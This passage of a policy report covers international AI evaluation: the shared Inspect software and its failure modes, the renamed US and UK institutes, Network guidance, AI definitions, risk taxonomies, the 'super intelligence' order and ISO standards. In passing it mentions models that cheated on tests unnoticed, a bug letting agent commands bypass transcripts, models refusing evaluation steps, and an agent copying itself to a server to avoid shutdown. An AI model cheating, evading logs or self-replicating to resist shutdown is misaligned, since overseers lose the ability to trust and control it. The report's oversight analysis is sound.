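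Another non-profit, Generality Labs, has since taken over. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) shows that by November 2026 the organisation accepted code changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else can report a fault and send in logs, or list their own test in a public register. Restricting code changes may well improve quality, but it leaves a small organisation in charge of code that governments rely on.

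### One program, different methods

Two institutes that both use Inspect may still test a model differently, because Inspect lets the tester choose the system prompt, the scaffolding (the code that turns a model into an agent) and the token budget. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used Inspect's standard agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. It warned that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in these three settings.

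Default graders can also make results misleading. In the documentation's example of a test with free-form answers, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the tester picks another grader, so two models compared this way get marks from different graders. Other tests use the same default grader for every model. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by default to judge a simulated phishing conversation. This keeps the marking consistent, but the judge's errors affect the results of every tester who keeps the default.

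The rule for counting repeated attempts, which made a big difference in the third joint exercise, can change by accident. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* counts a hacking task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds, but a tester who changes the number of runs and forgets to set a second option gets the average across runs instead.

Users of Inspect do not share all their tests. The US centre also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a private programming test called PortBench. The model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified (74% against 79%) and by 16 points on PortBench (44% against 60%). Someone with Inspect but without PortBench could check only the 5-point gap.

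Finally, evaluators can draw different conclusions from identical logs. The US centre combined its scores in a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. From the same results, another institute could publish only the percentage of tasks solved, or the cost of solving them, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did rather well.

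Inspect makes these choices easier to find. If an institute publishes its task and full log, another institute can see the prompt, the limits and the scoring rule, and change them one at a time. However, publishing the log is voluntary.

### The same bug everywhere

In engineering, a common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several systems meant to back each other up. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged this danger in their own project, writing that a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the research community.

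Suppose ten institutes write their own programs, and each program has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake on a particular test. On average, one of the ten scores will be wrong. There is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, but the institutes will probably notice because that score will differ from the others. If they instead share one program with a 2% chance of a serious mistake, the average number of wrong scores falls from 1 to 0.2. But when the shared program is wrong, all ten scores are wrong, and their agreement makes the result look well confirmed.

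In the pilot exercise, Singapore's scores looked suspicious only when compared with the American and British ones. If all three countries had used a shared program with the same low token limit, all the scores would have been low and no one would have had a reason to investigate.

More users also means more people who can find mistakes, and Inspect has had over 240 contributors. But the checks on individual tests have been modest. Abbas and colleagues describe how contributors ran a new version of a test on part of its data, often no more than 10% to 20% of it or $100 worth, and looked for a result within 5% of the published one. With 100 questions and a true score of 70%, chance gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If "within 5%" means within 5 percentage points, a version with a bug that lowers the score by 5 points will pass the check about half the time, and a correct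 version will fail it more than a quarter of the time.

Some faults never produce an odd score. Users told Arcadia Impact about tools that were set up badly and models that had cheated without anyone noticing. They also complained that tests sometimes behave differently after an update to software the tests depend on. Several wanted to check the code themselves before trusting it, which takes time but restores some of the independence that sharing removes.

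Bugs in the logging are a particular problem because testers use the logs to find other bugs. The UK AI Security Institute's recent fixes to Inspect include one for a bug that left out some test items when a program read the logs, and another for a bug that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript. If two institutes had compared their Inspect logs, both sets would have had the same gaps.

A shared collection can also have shared blind spots. The maintainers of Inspect Evals favoured tests that came from well-known groups, were often cited and had earlier results for comparison. These criteria are sensible for a small team, but a test for a new risk will do badly on all three.

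Abbas and colleagues proposed a database of trusted results so that organisations would not waste money repeating each other's tests. That would save computing time, but some repetition is useful. If an institute kept a second, independent program and ran one test in ten on both, it could catch mistakes that every user of the shared program would otherwise miss. This would add about a tenth to its running costs, plus the cost of maintaining the second program. All users would benefit from the check, so each has a reason to hope that another institute will pay for it.

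## The change of course at the US and UK institutes since 2025

When the UK institute released Inspect in 2024, the American and British governments broadly agreed on why they were testing AI. In 2025 both gave their institutes new names and priorities, and senior American officials began to describe AI safety as an obstacle to innovation. These changes test the theory that shared methods enforce themselves. If the theory is right, the methods should survive a change in politics, because even an institute with new priorities can no longer compare its results with others' if it drops them.

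If the shared methods survived the change of course, the two institutes would keep testing models together, and their guidance would stay compatible even where their new priorities gave them a reason to differ. One institute leaving the Network, publishing conflicting methods or no longer exchanging results would be a sign that the methods had not survived. Agreement on advice that every evaluator would follow anyway is not evidence for either outcome.

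### Paris, London and Washington

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US and the UK refused, while the other eight members of the Network all signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The refusal did not change either institute's mandate or staff, but it put the two governments on the same side. This split is therefore a better test of the methods shared across the whole Network than of those the US and the UK share with each other.

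Three days later the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle wrote that the institute would study risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit had been broader in 2023, when its stated goal was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* reports that the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the interior ministry.

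Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the UK institute's new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described a bigger change, in which cybersecurity and crime would replace the institute's work on "the risks of AI". The institute's later publications mostly support Kyle's account. UK AISI lists a test of whether models can copy themselves (April 2025), an investigation of misaligned models (November 2025) and £27 million of funding for alignment research (February 2026). In September 2025 it even published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, which closely resembles the misinformation work in its old remit.

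On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported, but he also wanted the centre to look for vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the centre would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while still evaluating safety. CAISI stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

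The centre's guidelines changed more than its place in the government. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated in January 2025, describes a draft on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models. A year later, the centre published a draft on how to run tests, which does not advise developers on what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Both could be right, because a government can keep its testing methods while changing its reasons for testing.

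The Network was the last to drop "safety" from its name, at the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and all ten members stayed. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK also became the Network's coordinator.

### What ten governments could agree on

On 12 February 2026, UK AISI published eight areas of consensus from the San Diego meeting and the members' other work. Each area still leaves much for evaluators to decide.

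| Area of consensus | What evaluators still decide |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives before testing | Which objectives |
| Report methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test | How much detail to publish |
| Fit the settings to the purpose, such as best-case or everyday performance | The purpose and the settings |
| Check quality, for example by reading transcripts | How many transcripts to read |
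| Describe each evaluation separately | The format of the report |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Which findings to stress |
| Strengthen validity, for example by estimating uncertainty | How to estimate it |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Which ones |

No institute is likely to argue for vague objectives or incomprehensible findings. The American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 would have satisfied most of the list, but nobody could convert one team's hacking score into the other's.

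The members' interests are more likely to clash over the five questions they left open. One is whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A government that adopts a risk model also takes a position on which harms matter, and the UK and US governments had both just revised their positions. The other four are what to prioritise when money is short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

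Three institutes have since published their own answers, which UK AISI summarises and which do not commit the other members. France's answer advises evaluators to identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore's explains how to test whole systems in realistic environments, and Canada's covers disclosure.

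The day after the list appeared, NIST published the American account of it, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It says that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" and gives the centre's aims in the Network, which include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British account mentions neither. Both governments could endorse the same eight points while describing them differently to their voters.

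### Rules for testers

The Network's first guidance document followed in July 2026. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of what models can do. It is more specific than the February list, and some of its advice takes substantial resources to follow.

The rule for dividing up a test is the costliest. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's score can overestimate its performance if they use the same tasks for the adjustments and the final score. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, and with any of them the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. The best of the twenty will probably score about 65% by luck alone, but its expected score on new tasks is still 50%.

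The guidance therefore recommends splitting the tasks three ways. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the reported score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test does not need such a large tuning set.

The rule makes each score less biased but can make scores from different institutes harder to compare. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks, so only about ten are left for the final score. With one attempt at each task, the standard error for a model that solves half of them rises from 8 percentage points to 16. Evaluators also have to make their own split if the test doesn't come with one. Two institutes that each pick ten of the 40 tasks at random will share only two or three on average. They could fix this by agreeing on one split, but the guidance recommends only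 that they document their own.

Under the guidance, evaluators may vary prompts and settings to suit the purpose of a test, but they should record the temperature, how much reasoning the model did, whether its safeguards were on, and which company ran it. The company matters because some providers run a compressed version of a model, which may be less capable. Setting the temperature to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, because the way a provider groups requests can change the answers. Evaluators should also keep full logs of the tested model and any AI judge that grades it, and record the versions of the model and the code.

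### Reading the logs

For more on logs, the guidance refers evaluators to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff from both institutes and several other organisations. The paper describes a procedure that starts with a broad question, such as whether a test worked as intended. The analyst organises the logs, reads some by hand and narrows the question to something measurable. Later steps include building scanners, which are programs or AI models that search logs for a pattern, and analysing the results statistically.

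Their running example is a Cybench test in which a model scored lower than expected. They read some of the transcripts and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. An institute that relied on the keyword search would attribute more of the failures to a lack of skill than one that used a better scanner on the same logs.

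The paper is good evidence that the two institutes' researchers still work together, but the partnership looks lopsided. Of the paper's 20 authors, 12 list the UK institute as an affiliation and one lists the US centre. Dubois and colleagues write that a standardised approach to log analysis "is still missing", and they propose one.

### What the guidance leaves out

The July guidance does not cover agents, tests of safeguards, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful, and advice on writing new tests or interpreting results.

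These exclusions remove most of what governments would argue about. A test of safeguards can show that a company's product is easy to misuse, and interpreting a score means deciding whether it is worrying. The exclusions also remove much of the institutes' own work. When the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 that same month, they had it attack a simulated company network, which is an agent task.

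Some of this has an innocent explanation. A new evaluator will probably run automated tests of models first, and the Network plans to turn to agents next. Many of the practices apply to agents anyway. But the document's readers are private evaluators, so even if they all follow it, governments could still test models differently from one another.

### The American draft

The guidance relies heavily on the US centre's draft on running tests, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and includes a glossary. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

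The Network's document has the first two parts, under nearly the same headings, and a glossary, but no counterpart to the third part. It mentions the American draft about ten times, usually to refer readers to it for more detail.

The Network did not simply copy the American draft, however. The three-way split comes from the UK institute's elicitation protocol, and the Network writes "capability elicitation" where the American draft has "performance optimisation".

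Relying on a draft has its own risk, because NIST can revise the text without asking the other nine members. The comments it received could lead to changes, particularly to the draft's coverage of agents. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered NIST recent findings on how reliable agents are.

Some of NIST's later work does not promote common tests, either. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August that helps organisations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". That is sensible for a hospital or a bank, but if many evaluators do it, fewer of their scores will be comparable.

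### Seventeen days without new models

A shared evaluation method is of little use to an institute that cannot get access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to the Reuters report *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The UK institute had no legal power to demand the models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) later listed this gap among the weaknesses of British AI policy.

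The administration soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could share models with Britain again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the interruption lasted 17 days and concluded that the UK institute could no longer assume it would have access.

None of this required the US to abandon a shared method. Withholding a model gave American agencies a head start and did not make American scores less comparable with earlier ones. Access to models can therefore break down even while every institute keeps to the agreed tests.

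The UK has been building ties that depend less on Washington. It signed agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. On 13 October, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), it renewed its 2024 partnership with Canada. The two governments will work on compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices that meet the other's standards. They will also regularly exchange evaluation methods, but they promised only to explore coordinated evaluations. These partnerships would make an American departure from the Network less damaging to the UK, although none of the partners is home to OpenAI or Anthropic.

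The UK institute also wants to influence how developers work. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. It invites companies to help write best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so it will again depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

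### Why the agreement held

The methods may have withstood the political change, since the US stayed in the Network, kept using British software and helped to write the paper on logs. Joint tests provide weaker evidence of this. The UK institute's blog lists joint tests with the Americans of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December 2024, both before release. The next joint test of a model on the list is that of Kimi K3, 19 months later. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so neither government had a commercial reason to protect it. The new mandate is a less likely reason for the American absence from the Network's joint exercises, because that absence began with an exercise published in February 2025, four months before Lutnick's announcement.

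Another explanation is that the members kept the agreement by narrowing it to points nobody disputes. This fits the eight areas of consensus very well. It fits the July guidance less well, because setting aside most of a test for tuning is a real burden for an evaluator. But the members put that burden on private evaluators, not on themselves.

The agreement may instead have held because the Americans supplied much of the text. As in the game with rival favourites, the government whose method wins has the least reason to leave, so the US staying does not show that it would accept someone else's draft. The other members' behaviour is more informative, because eight of them had signed the declaration that Washington rejected and still adopted guidance based on an American document. The theory predicts this for governments that would rather share another's method than work alone, but they would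 also have done it if they simply thought the draft was good.

The narrowing and the American draft together explain most of what the Network has published, whether or not the methods were robust. The best evidence that they were robust is the practical work, especially the shared software, since the US centre runs its evaluations on a program that another government designed.

By December 2026 the American mandate was 18 months old and the Network's guidance was less than five months old, whereas the OECD's system for chemical tests has lasted 45 years. No member has left the Network, so nobody knows what the consequences of leaving would be. The planned guidance on agents will be a harder test, because the US and the UK use agents to measure the hacking abilities that both now treat as a matter of national security.

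## Definitions, risk categories and the US switch to "super intelligence"

Governments have come closer to agreeing on what an AI system is than on how to test one. The OECD adopted a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023, and lawmakers in Europe and several US states have since written versions of it into law. Governments agree much less on how to classify AI risks. In September 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in most new documents.

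### Four definitions of an AI system

The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. By 2023 this had begun to look dated, because chatbots write essays, which are not obviously any of the three, and a model can pick up goals in training that nobody wrote down. The revised definition adds "content" to the list of outputs and covers objectives that are "explicit or implicit".

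The revision came as the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had its own definition, with an annex of techniques so broad that critics expected it to cover a lot of ordinary software. The final Act, adopted in 2024, drops the annex and takes the core of its definition almost word for word from the OECD. Its preamble gives legal certainty and international convergence as reasons for staying close to the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses nearly the same text, and Colorado and California passed close variants in 2024. Japan's 2025 law instead describes AI as technology that stands in for human abilities such as reasoning and judgement.

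Two other important definitions are older than the revision. The US Congress borrowed the OECD's 2019 wording for a statute in 2020. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, dates from 2022. The last column of the table applies each definition to a chess program that searches several moves ahead and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote by hand.

| | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs | Is the chess program AI? |
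|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statute (2020) | Human-defined | Makes outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Probably |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Human-defined | Generates outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Yes |
| OECD (2023) | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Probably |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | No, according to the Commission |

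The OECD and the EU disagree about the chess program even though both define AI using the verb "infer". The OECD's explanatory note treats inference mainly as the step from an input to an output, which the program performs every time it picks a move. The AI Act's preamble adds the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give this kind of chess program as an example of software outside the definition, but they are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

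Whether a program counts as an AI system matters for software that screens job applicants. The Act classes AI systems used for this purpose as high-risk, which brings duties such as keeping technical documentation and allowing for human oversight. Suppose a manager sets one program to give applicants three points for a degree and one for each year of experience, while another program learns the same numbers from past hiring decisions. The two rank every applicant identically, but only the second is clearly an AI system under the Act. A software company could save a good deal of money by arguing that its product is like the first.

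The EU therefore gave up little by adopting the OECD's wording, because it kept the power to interpret it. In exchange, companies that sell in several countries can mostly work from one list of their AI systems. Here *c* (the loss from being incompatible) seems larger than *g* (the gain from going one's own way), although the EU may simply have preferred the OECD's text to its own.

### Where loss of control belongs

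Risks have no equivalent of the OECD definition. In 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere published *The AI Risk Repository*, which collected 777 risks from 43 existing classifications. They sorted the risks into 23 types and found that the average classification covered only about a third of those types.

Loss of control is a good example because nearly everyone who worries about advanced AI discusses it. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for some 30 governments, described it in January 2025 as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The descriptions are similar, but the documents classify the risk differently, as do companies'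 frameworks for managing severe risks.

| | Where loss of control appears | What else is in that class |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Systemic risks | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Split between self-improvement, which it tracked, and several topics for further research | Biological and chemical weapons and hacking were also tracked |
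| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Misalignment, with automated AI research separate | No other risk |
| Meta (February 2025) | Nowhere | The framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons |

"Systemic risk" is the most confusing term here. In the International AI Safety Report it means wider effects on society, such as job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. In EU law it means large-scale risks from the most capable models. Loss of control is a systemic risk in the EU but not in the report, and job losses are not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. A government that asked two evaluators for "systemic risk" results could receive results from completely different tests.

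If an agent copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down, the report classes this as a malfunction. A developer that follows the Code has to assess the risk before selling the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework treated self-replication as a research topic, so OpenAI had not set a level of ability at which it would add safeguards. If a criminal had told the agent to copy itself, the report would seem to class the event as malicious use instead. The Code would still classify it the same way, because the Code is concerned with whether people can still control the model, whatever the cause.

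Translating between these schemes takes judgement. A European official looking for OpenAI's evidence on loss of control would have to collect it from several categories and might still find gaps. Developers also have a reason to care about the categories, which affect how much work they have to do. Most large Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, complaining that it went beyond the AI Act.

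### Evaluations and benchmarks

The terms for the tests themselves are also unsettled. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ends with a list of 27 terms, which defines an "evaluation" as a set of tasks presented to a model and a "testing run" as a set of evaluations. According to a footnote, others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

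If an institute reports that it ran three evaluations, readers who follow the Network's usage will think it ran three sets of tasks, while those who follow the other usage will think it ran three rounds of testing, each perhaps with dozens of benchmarks. The Network's own guidance mixes the two usages. It advises evaluators to start with a survey of public benchmarks and to record what each one is said to measure, but "benchmark" is not among the 27 terms.

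The term "elicitation" also causes confusion. Many evaluators use it to mean getting the highest score a model can reach. The Network's guidance defines it more broadly, as bringing out a level of ability relevant to whatever the test is meant to measure, which need not be the maximum. In the Network's pilot exercise, the British team used a basic prompt for the reading test and the American team used a carefully refined one. Under the broader definition, both teams could have elicited the model's ability properly, the British team for ordinary use and the American team for the model at its best. Under the narrower definition, the British team's elicitation was incomplete.

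Differences like these are irritating but easy to fix. The three-sentence footnote lets readers convert one usage into the other. But like a software converter, it also makes it easier for each evaluator to keep its own terms.

### The order of 29 September

Donald Trump tried out the new name at the United Nations in late September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which cites no consultation other than that poll.

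The order requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The stated reason is that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition, which gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has in the US Code, under the 2020 statute in the first table. The US government therefore changed only the term and kept the definition it had borrowed from the OECD.

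Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. Changing that would take an act of Congress. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, writes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to submit draft legislation defining super intelligence, along with any changes to existing references to AI.

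The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still used the borrowed definition. The adviser, Michael Kratsios, may have submitted a draft privately. Still, the White House changed the name within about a week of Trump's speech, while the legal definition was taking more than two months.

### A word that was already taken

"SI" is hard to translate because "superintelligence" was already used for something else. In the AI industry it usually means a system, so far hypothetical, that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A bill in Congress gives it a third meaning. Roll Call reported the proposal in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) on 23 September, six days before Trump's order. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers any AI system that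 can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

| | A spam filter | A model that matches people across a broad range of tasks | A system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Sanders-Casar bill | No | Yes | Yes |
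| Usual meaning in the industry | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a federal agency asks its suppliers whether they use SI. A company whose most advanced system is a spam filter should answer yes, because a spam filter makes decisions that affect a virtual environment, but most people answering for such a company would probably say no. Dickey expects this kind of problem to be the order's main practical effect, since companies will see "SI" in agency documents and "AI" in laws, contracts and their own policies, and the two terms will not always cover the same systems.

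### Who uses the new name

Federal officials have mostly complied, according to Giella, but not consistently. In October the State Department extended the term beyond the documents listed in the order. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports on an internal cable that applies it to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. Yet in December the department's page on Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, called the programme a "Super Intelligence" effort and then used "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

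These are the agencies Trump can give orders to. He has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but he has no authority over what Congress or the states call the technology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for models that come close to or exceed the usual, much higher standard for superintelligence.

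No allied government or international standards body appears to have responded formally to the order. Two weeks after the order, Britain and Canada renewed what they still call an AI security partnership. ISO/IEC 22989 still defines the term "artificial intelligence". Wiley warned that the order could have wider effects if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws, but so far foreign institutions seem to have ignored the new term.

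NIST had to move quickly because it is a federal agency. *Super intelligence*, its main page on AI since 2017, had its new title by the afternoon after Trump signed the order. The AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide that the page links to, kept its name. The US centre was renamed for the second time in 16 months, and its abbreviation changed from CAISI to CAISSI, in which "AI" now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

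### Measuring uplift under a new name

The centre's testing work can help show whether more than the name has changed. On 24 November it published a draft for comment, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Apart from "SI", the title uses familiar terms. The title announcing the centre's January draft on automated tests began with the same words, and "uplift" is the usual term for how much a model improves people's ability to do something. The Network's guidance describes uplift studies as comparing people who use AI with a status quo such as an internet search.

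Suppose researchers randomly split 200 volunteers into two equal groups to attempt a laboratory task. One group can use a model and the internet, and the other only the internet. If 30 people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly −2 to 22 and the model may not have helped at all. The calculation is the same whether the model is called AI or SI, so a British institute could run the same study as a test of AI uplift and compare its results with the American ones.

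The new term could affect the method if its meaning changed. If the centre used "SI" in the industry's usual sense, it would test only models that surpass the best human minds, and would have nothing to test yet. Under the order's definition, it can keep testing the same models. The method is not yet final, as NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

There are still small drawbacks. The January draft was numbered NIST AI 800-2 and the new one is NIST SP 2400-801, so anyone looking for the centre's guidance has to know that it is split between two numbering systems. NIST may have changed the system because the old one had "AI" in its name. If NIST renumbers the final version of the January draft, the Network will need to update the references in its guidance.

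### Why labels are easy to abandon

The American case fits the theory, but it is not an encouraging example of self-enforcement. Abandoning a shared label unilaterally should hurt the party that does it, and it did hurt the United States a little, through mixed-up websites and questions from suppliers. But almost any reader can replace "SI" with "AI", so *c* is tiny, and even a small political gain from using a name the president likes would exceed it. Other governments lost even less and had no reason to follow or retaliate.

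The US switch causes somewhat more trouble than an invented word would have, because "superintelligence" also means a superhuman system. A foreign official who reads that an American agency is deploying SI may believe that the agency has such a system, or may wonder whether it is bluffing. Kratsios used the term on 23 September in a speech to the UN Security Council, where such a misunderstanding could matter.

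The legal effect of switching to "super intelligence" would depend more on how Congress defined the term than on the name itself. Wiley expects a new federal definition to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, as well as research programmes at other agencies. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with a term that covered only superhuman systems, NIST could lose clear authority to write standards for the AI that hospitals and banks use today. If Congress kept the broad definition under the new name, little would change beyond the wording.

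When duties depend on a definition, small differences in wording become worth fighting over, though governments can still agree, as the EU showed when it adopted the OECD's definition. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a person who developed a banned system could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The ban applies to systems that "match or exceed" human performance, and deleting "match or" could decide whether some models already on sale are legal. Developers would lobby much harder over those two words than they did over the new name. The heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, among others, endorsed that name by signing the document that Stanciuc describes Trump posting online.

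## ISO/IEC and European standards for AI testing

The committee JTC 1/SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 22989, which defines "artificial intelligence", and also writes standards for testing AI. A European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes others for companies that sell in the EU, and China has its own standards. Companies would save money if everyone used the same standards, but each government would prefer those standards to be its own, because companies elsewhere would then have to adapt.

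### Drafts and ballots

ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) traces the committee to a resolution at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok. Each country takes part through one national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom. According to ISO, ANSI also provides the secretariat, and Wael Diab will chair the committee until the end of 2027.

A new standard begins with a proposal. At least two thirds of the participating countries that vote must support it, and at least five must promise to send experts. The experts write a draft and revise it as countries comment, and then all the countries vote on it over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. An eight-week ballot on the final text usually follows. The process typically takes about three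 years.

If 32 countries vote, it takes nine votes against a draft to block it. The United States and China have one vote each, whereas the EU's 27 members could block a draft if enough of them took part and agreed.

Delegations represent countries, but many of the experts work for companies. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) includes a dashboard of JTC 21's projects. The dashboard lists the editor of the international terminology standard under Germany and IBM, and the editor of a companion standard on machine learning under the UK and Microsoft.

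### What the testing standards cover

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The following are the most relevant to testing.

| Standard | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors who certify organisations under 42001 | Published in 2025 |
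| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to choose and apply tests | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language-processing systems | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance at tasks such as classification | Revision in development in July 2026 |

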